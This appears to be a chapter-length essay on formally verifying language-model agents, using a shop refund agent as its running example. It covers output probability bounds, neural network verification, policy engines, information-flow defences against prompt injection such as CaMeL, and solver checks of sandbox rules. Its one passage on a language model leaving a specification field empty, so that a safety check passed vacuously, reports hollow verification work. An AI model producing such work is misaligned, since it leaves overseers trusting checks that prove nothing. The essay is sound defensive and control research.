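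Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, look for violations that are too rare for sampling to find. Their program uses patterns in the language model's internal activations to guess which branches lead to harmful text, and explores those first. It computes a lower bound on the probability of a violation by adding up the probabilities of only the harmful outputs it has reached, so a bad guess wastes time but cannot make the bound wrong. In tests on Phi-4 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, random sampling with the same budget found no violations, so its lower bound was zero. The guided search usually proved a positive lower bound, though the highest was only about 1.3 in a million. A positive lower bound shows that a violation can happen, but proving that a language model is safe would take an upper bound.

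Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, instead shrink the tree by keeping only the most likely tokens at each step, then verify the truncated text generator with a probabilistic model checker. If we keep two options per step in the toy tree and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, three outputs remain, and the truncated tree's probability of a violation is exactly 4.3 per cent. The full tree's probability could be anywhere from 4 to 10 per cent. The shop could close this gap by running its agent with the same cut-off, because customers would then be using the generator that was verified.

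### From one prompt to all prompts

A bound proved for the message about the broken mug guarantees nothing about the next customer's message. Changing even one word changes the function's input, which can change any probability in the tree. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token messages, so nobody can build a tree for each.

Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random from a defined collection and computed bounds for each one. In the email task, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that, for every model, at least 42 per cent of the prompts in the collection had more than a 10 per cent chance of producing a leaked address. The result for each sampled prompt is proved, but the conclusion about the whole collection is a statistical inference from 300 prompts, and it doesn't extend to prompts outside that collection.

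At the reported speed, one graphics processor could handle a day's 10,000 refund prompts in about 14 hours, if the outputs were equally short. The shop would then have up to 10,000 proved bounds, all for past conversations. To cover future messages, a method has to prove bounds that hold for a whole set of inputs at once.

### Neural network verification

Researchers have worked on that problem for years as neural network verification. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard formulation, which is to show that no input in a set $X$ makes a network $f$ produce an output in a set $S$ of unsafe outputs.

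The property that researchers check most often is local robustness. An image classifier that assigns the image $x$ to class $c$ is locally robust there if no small change to the image changes the class:

$$\forall x':\; \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(x') > \max_{j \ne c} f_j(x')$$

Here $f_j$ is the network's score for class $j$, and $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One proof covers every image within that distance, which testing could never do. It shows that all these images get the same class as $x$, but not that the class is correct.

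A fast verifier can fail to prove a true property of a network because its bounds are too loose. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The result is always zero. A verifier that tracks only the range of each term computes that both lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds the result between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the result stays below 0.5. The verifier can prove it by splitting the problem into two cases. If $x$ is negative, both terms are zero. Otherwise, the result is $x - x = 0$.

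The fast verifier is sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever it proves is true but it fails to prove some true statements. Splitting the problem into cases can make it complete, but each ReLU may double the number of cases, so a network with 100 ReLUs could require up to $2^{100}$ cases.

A much better exact method probably does not exist. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that for networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input leads to a specified output, such as an unsafe one. The problem is in NP because once we know which linear piece each unit of the network is using, only a linear program remains, and computers can solve those in polynomial time. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a network can encode a logical formula so that it reaches the specified output exactly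 when some assignment makes the formula true. Sälzer and Lange also supplied a bound on the size of the numbers involved, which an earlier proof had left out, and showed that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Unless P equals NP, every exact method will take longer than polynomial time on some networks, though it can still be fast on many others. The theorem does not apply directly to language models, which use smoother functions. However, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for certain smooth networks when the question allows a small numerical tolerance.

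### What verifiers can handle

Neural network verification has an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams competed on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools on 24 regular and 6 additional benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

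These success rates come from networks of modest size. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, from a 2022 benchmark. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The benchmark for vision transformers contains two, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and its designers shrank them to make verification possible. The smallest language model in the BEAVER tests is more than 50,000 times as large. Size is only one obstacle. The competition also includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some of them containing transformers, but only five input numbers vary in that benchmark.

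Making a network easier to verify has drawbacks. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. On a common ten-class dataset, with the smaller of two perturbation sizes, the best classifier labelled 85 per cent of images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify only 60 per cent as both correct and robust. Across six such classifiers, about 5 per cent of the 60,000 verification attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

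Verifiers can also be wrong. Many prove properties of a network computed with exact real numbers, but computers round the numbers when they run it. Under the competition's earlier rules, which allowed a small tolerance, one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but say that cases very close to a boundary may still depend on the software that runs the network. They counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for one tool and 58 for another, compared with 1 for the winner. Anyone who relies on such a proof therefore has to trust the verifier too. Several research groups are working on verifiers whose proofs a simpler program can check.

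One benchmark that comes close to the refund agent's situation uses classifiers that sort messages to a chatbot, for example by whether they ask if the chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. Generated rewordings of a sentence give a set of these lists, and a verifier must prove that the network assigns the same class to every point in the smallest box containing them. A shop could verify a small filter in the same way. However, a customer's new wording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and the language model that produces the numbers remains unverified.

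*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that these methods work only on small networks so far, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for networks with billions of parameters. Even then, proving local robustness would give the shop much less than it needs, because an agent that approves an unjustified refund however the customer words the request is still locally robust.

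### What undecidability rules out

Some writers argue that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle, usually starting from Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given property of this kind.

Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever refunds too much. Take any program $Q$ that issues no refunds, and write a new program that runs $Q$ and then refunds €1,000 for an €18 mug. The new program refunds too much exactly when $Q$ finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether $Q$ finishes, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every such $Q$.

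The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. Engineers can still verify particular programs, as the proofs about the seL4 kernel show, and they can build a checker that answers "don't know" when it fails to find a proof. An engineer who is free to design the program can also avoid the difficult cases, for example by comparing the amount with the order price directly before the only line that pays out money.

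A single call to a language model falls outside the theorem. Its vocabulary and input length are both limited, so there are finitely many prompts, and in principle one could build the output tree for each, though this would take an absurd amount of computation. The theorem can apply when the model runs in a loop. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that even very narrow networks can carry out any computation if they can process their own output an unlimited number of times. With a limited number of steps and a small tolerance, the problem is back in NP. Capping the number of rounds therefore makes an agent easier to verify as well as cheaper to run.

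### Testing an impossibility result

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes further in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that no method can verify a truly general AI and that a system can have a lasting safety certificate only once it has stopped changing. The first claim requires the verifier to be fast, always correct and always able to reach an answer for every system in a very broad class. It also assumes that a general AI can carry out any computation. He concedes that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed, finite system, though the search may take impossibly long. The refund agent is such a system, because its weights are fixed and its rounds are limited. For the shop, the theorem therefore adds little to the known problem that exhaustive search is too slow.

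The second claim concerns systems that rewrite themselves. The paper models an update as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and assumes that this rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update preserves its safety. This result does not justify Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system that eventually stops changing can have a lasting certificate.

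The following system is a counterexample. Call a program safe if it returns an answer for every input. Let each update replace the current program $g$ with a program that returns $g(y) + 1$ on input $y$ if $g(y) = g(0)$, and otherwise runs forever. This update makes some safe programs unsafe, such as the one that simply returns its input, so it meets the paper's conditions. Start with the program that always returns 0. The first update produces a program that always returns 1, the second produces one that always returns 2, and so on. The system never stops changing, yet a one-line induction proves that every version is safe. The theorem shows only that no single algorithm can be right about all programs under such an update rule. Developers can choose which updates to allow, and can reject any that comes without a proof.

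Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a related result and are more careful about its scope. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three. Their proof constructs a program that queries the system on whether that same program will finish, and runs forever if the answer is yes. A safe system can therefore never answer yes, although people who trust the system can prove that the program finishes. A refund agent could decline to answer such a question and still do its job. Panigrahy and Sharan note that the result does not apply under looser definitions, which might be good enough in practice.

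### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover an AI's effects on the world, not only the behaviour of a network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the risk of harm stays below a stated bound. ARIA, a British government research agency, took up this agenda in its Safeguarded AI programme, which began under Dalrymple's direction.

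*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control an AI much more intelligent than people, because even such an AI cannot do what is provably impossible. They want hardware that won't run a program without a proof that it is safe, and DNA-making machines that won't produce a sequence without a proof that it is harmless.

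Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, but the dangers are in the physical world. For example, engineers for the Mars rover Perseverance used formal verification to search for design errors in its landing software, but their proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. A proof for the DNA proposal would require predicting what an unfamiliar virus does to a human body. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was near the limit of the science. Dickson accepts that models can give useful estimates of risk, but not that these estimates are guarantees.

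Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes similar points in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He considers the weights of even a small language model far too large to verify. He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that it matches reality. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doubts such software can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

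His first point is right about proofs that cover large sets of prompts, although the BEAVER results show that one can prove something about a single prompt even for a model with 70 billion parameters. He goes too far in saying that treating rounded numbers as exact makes a proof irrelevant, since the rounding error matters close to a boundary and some verifiers account for it. His argument about world models is harder to answer. It also applies to probabilistic guarantees, such as AgentGuard's bounds, because someone still has to justify the model's probabilities.

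Omohundro replies to critics that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary software or machines. He points out that the physical laws of everyday life are known, and that each branch of engineering has formal models with tested design rules. His main aim is to secure the infrastructure around AI, such as software, cryptography and hardware, against a specified class of attackers. An untrusted AI could then propose a design with a proof, and a simple trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design.

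This is a good answer to arguments from Rice's theorem, and it narrows the claim to something engineers partly know how to do. It is less useful for the DNA example, since nobody designed the human body to be verifiable. Harm to others is also hard to specify, even when everything involved is software. Proving that a program never pays out more than a customer paid requires the program and the payment record, but proving that it never triggers a fault in anyone else's computer would require a description of all those computers.

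Proofs now take less work, which changes part of this dispute. Critics used to point out, fairly, that engineers rarely verify real systems even though proofs would be valuable. One reason was the labour involved. Omohundro expected AI systems to reach the level of a mathematics PhD at proving theorems by 2026, and they have. AI can also build verification tools. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to create Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months. It settled 3,108 of the regular problems, 56 fewer than the winner. The objection about labour is therefore much weaker than it was, at least for software. The objections about the physical world and about defining harm stand, because people must still decide what to prove and which assumptions to make, however little work the proof takes.

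Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections have little force against a proof about the refund limit, because the world model can consist of little more than the order record and the payment interface, and the specification only compares two numbers. They matter a great deal for a proof that an AI will never harm anyone.

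## Restricting what the agent can do and proving the restriction holds

Developers who can prove little about a language model can still control which of its proposed actions take effect. They give the agent a small set of tools, put a policy engine between the model and the tools, and prove that this ordinary software keeps every action within the rules. The model remains unpredictable, but the proof doesn't depend on how it behaves.

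### The central theorem

Let $s_t$ be the state of the shop's records after $t$ steps, and let $a_t$ be the action that the language model proposes next. The policy is a function $\mathrm{ok}(s, a)$ that returns true or false. The engine executes $a_t$ if $\mathrm{ok}(s_t, a_t)$ is true and otherwise changes nothing. If the engine follows this rule and every action with an effect passes through it, then every executed action satisfies the policy, whatever the language model proposes.

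On its own, this theorem does little more than restate its premises. It becomes useful when combined with an invariant, a condition $I$ on the records that should always hold. This requires showing that $I$ holds at the start and that no allowed action can break it.

$$I(s_0), \qquad \forall s, a:\; I(s) \wedge \mathrm{ok}(s,a) \;\Rightarrow\; I(\mathrm{do}(s,a))$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(s,a)$ is the state after the engine executes $a$. We prove by induction that $I$ holds after every step. $I$ holds after zero steps. Suppose it holds after $t$ steps, and the language model proposes $a_t$. If the engine blocks the proposal, the records stay the same and $I$ still holds. If the engine executes it, then $\mathrm{ok}(s_t, a_t)$ is true, so $I(s_{t+1})$ holds by the second fact.

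For the €18 mug order, the invariant is that the total refunded lies between €0 and €18. The policy allows a refund only if the amount is positive and the new total is at most €18. The language model first proposes a refund of €180, which the engine blocks, so the total stays at €0. The model then proposes €10, which the engine allows, and the total becomes €10. When the model proposes another €10, the engine blocks it because the total would reach €20.

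Because $a_t$ can be any action, the proof holds even if the language model proposes the worst possible action at the worst moment. It therefore still holds if a customer tricks the model or the shop switches to a different one.

*Containment Verification* turns this pattern into a machine-checked proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The paper declares the language model as a procedure with no body, so Dafny must assume it could return any action of the right type. It then defines a simple machine that states the policy and a detailed one that models the agent's software. Dafny checks that every step of the detailed machine matches a permitted step of the simple one. The paper applies this method to PocketFlow, a small agent framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. It proves that the modelled software reads files only inside one folder, calls only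 listed tools and stops after a fixed number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the software.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for that project, and one result shows why people still need to read them. When the specification template did not fit the agent, a language model that could see the agent's code left the relevant field empty. The safety condition then applied to an empty list, so it was vacuously true, like the rule about the renamed refund tool. The specification still passed all three automatic quality checks.

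### What the premises require

The easiest way to keep an action within the rules is to make the forbidden version impossible to express. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder the right to do one particular thing. The shop's refund tool could hold a credential that lets it return money only to the card that paid for the order. The language model has no access to the credential, and the tool takes no destination argument, so the model cannot direct a refund to another account. This is a capability constraint, which limits the actions that can take effect and is enforced outside the language model.

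The guarantee depends heavily on how narrow the tools are. If one of the agent's tools is a general command line, the engine detects only that the agent has requested to run a command, and a proof that the agent uses only approved tools establishes almost nothing.

Restricting an agent's tools can help even when nobody proves that the restriction holds. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares defences against prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions meant to hijack it. In one defence, a language model chooses the relevant tools from the task description before the agent runs. With this defence, attacks succeeded in 6.5 per cent of cases, and the agent completed 69.7 per cent of ordinary tasks, against 67.1 per cent with no defence. A classifier that looks for injected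 text kept attack success to a similar 7.9 per cent, but task completion fell to 42.1 per cent. With only 76 tasks, the restricted agent's small gain over the undefended one may be chance, but its task completion at least did not fall. The refund agent needs the same three tools every day, so the shop can write its tool list by hand.

Under default denial, the engine blocks any action that no rule permits. Listing forbidden actions and allowing everything else fails silently when the list is incomplete. Suppose the shop renames its refund tool and forgets to update the rules. Under default denial, the engine blocks every refund and customers soon complain. If the engine allowed anything not forbidden, refunds would continue with no limit. Cedar, an open policy language that several agent systems now use, has default denial built in. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*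 explains that a rule forbidding an action also overrides any rule permitting it, regardless of the order of the rules. Someone who adds a prohibition therefore doesn't need to check whether a permission elsewhere cancels it.

Complete mediation is the security term for the premise that every action with an effect passes through the engine. If the agent starts a program that opens its own network connection, an engine that inspects tool calls doesn't control that program. The operator has to block such routes in the system the agent runs on, usually with a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses the agent's processes can reach. For the refund agent, the payment system should also reject any request that doesn't come from the engine. Refunds that staff issue by hand from a separate program create a similar gap, because the engine's running total doesn't include them.

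For the refund cap, the trusted base includes the written policy, the engine, the order and payment records, the payment system's credential check, the proof checker, the compiler that turns verified code into a running program, and the operating system and hardware underneath. It excludes the language model, its prompt and its training. This is the main attraction of the method, because the shop can enforce the cap with components that engineers know how to inspect instead of relying on a model that nobody can verify.

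### Tracking where data came from

A rule about amounts and addresses can miss a problem with their origin. Suppose a customer attaches a document that states the price of the mug as €180, and the agent reads the price from there instead of from the order database. Information-flow tracking addresses this by giving each piece of data a label that lists its sources. When software combines two pieces of data, the result carries both labels:

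$$\mathrm{label}(f(x,y)) = \mathrm{label}(x) \cup \mathrm{label}(y)$$

The best-known agent design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models. One receives the user's request, but none of the data tools return, and writes a short program of tool calls. The other extracts values, such as a date or a name, from untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, updates the labels and checks the policy before each tool call.

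For the broken mug, the program would look up the order, extract the reason for the complaint from the customer's message, and refund the price. The price is labeled "order database" and the reason is labeled "customer message". If a policy requires the refund amount to come only from the order database, the interpreter blocks any refund whose amount depends on what the customer wrote, even through a calculation. Text in the message also cannot add a second refund, because the program is written before a language model reads the message.

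CaMeL trusts the person who makes the request. That suits a personal assistant, but a shop's agent takes requests from customers, and the shop does not trust them to decide what it pays them. The shop would have to generate CaMeL's programs from its own procedures and treat the whole customer message as untrusted data.

Studies differ on how much such protection reduces task success. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84 per cent. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a much larger loss with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. Task success fell from 63.5 per cent to 30.0 per cent, while the attack success rate fell from 30.7 per cent to zero. Model size may explain part of the difference, because CaMeL requires a correct program before any data arrives, and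 weaker models are worse at planning that far ahead.

*SPA* (2026) tests agents that also plan first, with and without the label checks. The checks reduced task success from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent and successful attacks from 0.4 per cent to zero. Planning first had already stopped almost every attack in that test, so the checks added very little protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by contrast, reports a large benefit from the policy checks in CaMeL itself. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one language model, and turning them on stopped every attack, though task success again dropped sharply. The two results are compatible because a fixed plan prevents injected text from adding an action, but not from supplying a bad argument to an action already in the plan. The value of the checks therefore depends on which attacks the operator expects.

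Some newer designs avoid the loss. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes data-flow rules that raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7 per cent and cut attacks by 23.7 per cent. However, for Kimi K2.5, a language model that was already nearly perfect, the rules blocked some safe actions while eliminating attacks. An agent with a fixed job should lose less than these general assistants, because engineers know its few procedures in advance and can test a policy against each one.

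### Searching for a counterexample

The central theorem guarantees that the engine follows the rules. Someone still has to show that the rules, taken together, achieve what the shop wants. A solver can do this. Z3, the solver in several of the systems below, takes a set of formulas and searches for values that make them all true. Let $P(x)$ mean that the policy allows the situation $x$, and let $R(x)$ mean that $x$ meets the requirement. The solver then looks for an $x$ that satisfies

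$$P(x) \wedge \neg R(x)$$

If the solver finds a case that the policy allows but the requirement forbids, it returns that case. If it proves that no such case exists, the policy meets the requirement in every situation the formulas describe, including those nobody thought to test. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding Z3 checks to CEL, a language for short policy expressions. AI agents now write such policies, and a policy fitted too closely to the existing tests may fail badly on other inputs.

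Suppose the refund engine has a single rule, which blocks any refund above 200 dollars, and the owner wants no customer to receive more than 200 dollars in a day. (Leave manager approvals aside.) For two refunds to one customer on one day, the solver searches for amounts $r_1$ and $r_2$ with

$$0 < r_1 \le 200 \;\wedge\; 0 < r_2 \le 200 \;\wedge\; r_1 + r_2 > 200$$

It might return $r_1 = r_2 = 150$, the same amounts as for the two broken lamps earlier. The engine would allow both refunds, although it has no bug.

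To fix this, the engine can keep a running total $T$ for each customer and day, starting at zero. It allows a refund $r$ only if $r > 0$ and $T + r \le 200$, and then adds $r$ to the total. Checking two refunds is no longer enough, because a customer could receive many small ones. Instead, the solver checks the induction step for an arbitrary total and an arbitrary refund:

$$0 \le T \le 200 \;\wedge\; r > 0 \;\wedge\; T + r \le 200 \;\wedge\; T' = T + r \;\wedge\; \neg(0 \le T' \le 200)$$

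No values satisfy this, since $T'$ is positive and at most 200. The cap therefore holds after any number of refunds. In the example, the first refund raises the total to 150, and the engine blocks the second because it would raise the total to 300.

Without the condition $r > 0$, the solver finds a counterexample. If $T = 0$ and $r = -100$, the new total is −100, which allows 300 dollars of later refunds.

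The refund total also has to cover the right period and the right customer. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes rules that depend on earlier events, including a cap on the money an agent can commit in one session. With a per-session cap, a customer who opened two conversations with the shop in one day could receive twice the limit. The shop has to store the total with the customer's account so that it carries over between conversations.

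A limit on a shared total can fail when two requests are checked at the same time. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents with a joint budget of 100,000 dollars, where one may spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. Each purchase fits the budget, but if both agents check it before either has spent anything, they spend 105,000. Similarly, two simultaneous conversations with one refund customer can both read a total of zero and both pay 150. The induction holds only if the engine completes each step before it starts the next, so the database must read the total, compare it with the limit and update it as one indivisible operation. Sterling's design achieves this by letting agents only propose changes, which a single coordinating program accepts or rejects after checking the whole state. The engine should also update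 the total before it sends the payment. If it crashes in between, the total is too high and the customer has to wait, whereas the reverse order could lead to a second payment.

### What current systems prove

Companies and researchers have begun to build these checks into agent software, and they often say they have proved that the agent is safe. Their proofs cover different things, so an operator needs to know which part of the safety argument each one supports.

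OpenShell is an open-source runtime from NVIDIA that runs each agent in its own sandbox and enforces policies at the system level, out of the agent's reach. Its policy prover is meant for long-running agents that need new permissions as they work. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes using Z3 for containment queries, which check whether one policy allows anything that another does not. If $P_{\text{new}}$ is the proposed policy and $P_{\text{max}}$ is the most the operator will allow, the solver searches for a request that satisfies $P_{\text{new}} \wedge \neg P_{\text{max}}$. This checks only the written policy, so the sandbox must still be trusted to enforce it.

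Such searches are useful because the parts of a sandbox policy interact. *Policy Prover* also runs Z3 on a sandbox's policy, and its documentation describes a read-only file system that another setting makes writable, and a list of approved connections that becomes too permissive because one entry covers a wide range of ports. In both cases, each line looks reasonable to a reviewer who reads it on its own.

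In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that OpenShell was replacing its rules in YAML, a general configuration format, with Cedar. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives three reasons: Cedar is an open standard, it could later support rules about earlier events, and comparing two Cedar policies is decidable. Decidable means that an algorithm can always determine whether one policy is more permissive than the other. This is possible because Cedar policies have no loops and evaluating them cannot change anything. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can do the same for arbitrary programs. Raman lists the prover and the rules about earlier events as future work, so an operator who needs a running total would have to supply it to the policy as data.

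AWS Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, also checks the rules. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that it denies access to tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts policies from a company's procedures, and the service uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and find paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. This helps the team judge whether the drafted rules match what the company meant, which the solver can't determine. AWS has used similar reasoning for years to check whether a storage bucket is open to the internet.

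*Tether* goes further, because its developers verified the policy engine itself and also gave users a way to prove properties of their rules. The engine keeps a record of earlier actions, so it can enforce rules that depend on the past. It also needs a description of each action, but when an agent runs commands on a computer, the tool call doesn't always show what those commands do. Tether therefore runs the commands in a sandbox and infers what they do from the processes they start, the files they touch and the network calls they make. If this inference is wrong, the verified engine could apply the rules correctly to a wrong description of the action. The developers test the sandbox component by fuzzing, which is running it on large numbers of generated inputs. The refund agent avoids most of this difficulty because its three tools have names and typed arguments.

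Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, deals with skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The method has three layers:

1. A program analyses the scripts without running them and computes a set of effects that includes everything they could do. It works on summaries of values, for example a pattern that covers all the file paths a script might open. If the whole set lies within the declared capabilities, so does every run.
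2. A type checker examines each tool call and rejects any that needs an undeclared capability.
3. A solver searches sequences of calls up to a fixed length for a violation. With ten declared capabilities, one symbol for everything else and sequences of eight calls, there are $11^8$, or about 214 million, sequences to cover.

Each skill includes its proof, so the software that loads the skill can check the proof without trusting whoever produced it. But a skill passes more easily if it declares more capabilities than it needs. If it declares that it can issue refunds, the proof shows that it stays within that capability, whatever refunds it issues. Metere argues that the operator can at least see excessive declarations and refuse to load the skill.

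The same idea works for policies that an agent writes for itself. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) describes a system based on a part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. The agent can write policies for its own execution, such as when to condense a conversation that has grown too long. A verifier proves that each policy satisfies a set of rules before loading it. A careless or manipulated agent can still write a bad policy, but the verifier will reject it if it breaks one of those rules.

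| System | What the proof establishes | What the operator must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell's policy prover | The written policy allows nothing beyond a stated limit | The sandbox that enforces the policy |
| AWS Greenlight | The rules have no conflicts or unapproved paths of the kinds it checks | The gateway or sandbox that enforces the rules |
| Tether | The engine applies its rules correctly, and the rules have the properties the user proved | The sandbox's description of each action |
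| Metere's three layers | A skill stays within its declared capabilities | The choice of capabilities to declare |
| Containment Verification | A model of the agent's software emits only permitted actions | The match between that model and the running program |

For the refund cap, the shop needs a proof that the rules imply the cap and a proof that the engine obeys the rules. A solver provides the first in well under a page of formulas, and the second is a proof about the engine's code.

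### Proving the enforcement code

An engine can have a flawless policy and still fail because of a programming error. A long message might overflow a buffer and overwrite the running total, or two threads might update the total at once. Until recently, few organisations had the resources to prove that their code was free of such errors. Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

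The same publication reports a project in which Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each library there already has small test programs that feed it generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications. A test that tries millions of inputs became a theorem about all inputs up to a fixed size, which Claude then had to prove.

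*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) reports that the proofs cover compiled machine code for RISC-V processors, with inputs of up to 64 megabytes, and that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Nobody has to read all those lines, which would be too many for a person, because the proof checker Rocq rejects invalid proofs, as Lean does. Trying to prove the theorems also exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Such errors had to be fixed before the proof could succeed.

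These theorems prove only that the test programs, running in a single thread, never crash with a memory error, so calling the library "verified" overstates the result. Any part of the library that the test programs never call remains unproved. A policy engine serves many conversations at once, and a single-threaded proof doesn't rule out a race condition between two refunds. Most importantly, memory safety is only a small part of correctness, since a memory-safe engine can still approve every refund, whatever the amount.

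The refund engine needs a proof that its code computes the right verdict. OpenNET reports that Claude produced a proof of this stronger kind in the same project, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to its published standard. A refund engine is simpler than a decompressor, since it reads a total, compares two numbers and writes a new total. The surrounding parts, such as the database and the code that handles many requests at once, are harder to verify.

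Engineers can prove properties of a formal model, the source code or the compiled program, and the trusted base shrinks at each step. A proof about a hand-written model doesn't establish that the code matches the model. The Dafny proof for PocketFlow narrows that gap because a compiler generates the running Python from the verified source, but the operator then has to trust the compiler. A proof about the compiled program doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the instruction set most servers use, which is harder to model than RISC-V. The proof covers the program's behaviour from start to finish, including the standard C library built into it.

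Developers have started to formalise agent software itself. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had the language model Opus 5.5 formalise the company's software kit for building agents, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not prove the code correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification.

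### Harm within the rules

Suppose the shop's engine enforces a cap of 200 dollars per customer per day, the rules imply the cap, and a proof covers the compiled code. With 10,000 customers a day, the agent could still pay out 2 million dollars daily in refunds that nobody was owed, without breaking the cap. It could also send false information to the right email address, or refuse every valid request.

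A tighter restriction reduces the possible loss. If the shop caps all refunds at 20,000 dollars a day, it can lose at most that much to refunds in a day. But on a day with many genuine complaints, the engine will also block refunds that customers are owed. Rules about the sequence of actions can prevent some other mistakes, such as paying a refund before looking up the order.

No rule of this kind can separate a justified refund from an unjustified one when both look the same in the data, because the engine's decision depends only on the records $s$ and the proposed action $a$. If one customer's mug arrived broken and another customer falsely claims that theirs did, but the orders, messages and proposed refunds are otherwise identical, then $\mathrm{ok}(s,a)$ is the same for both, and the engine must approve both refunds or neither. More data would help, such as a photo or a carrier's damage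 report, but someone would then have to judge the photo.

Information-flow tracking has the same limit. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently designed systems failed on the same few cases, and interprets those cases as the limit of what such defences can do. In one, a user asks the agent to make a payment according to a document. The labels correctly record that the payment details came from the document, which the user authorised as a source, but they cannot record whether its contents are true.

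## Checking plans, actions and results against rules

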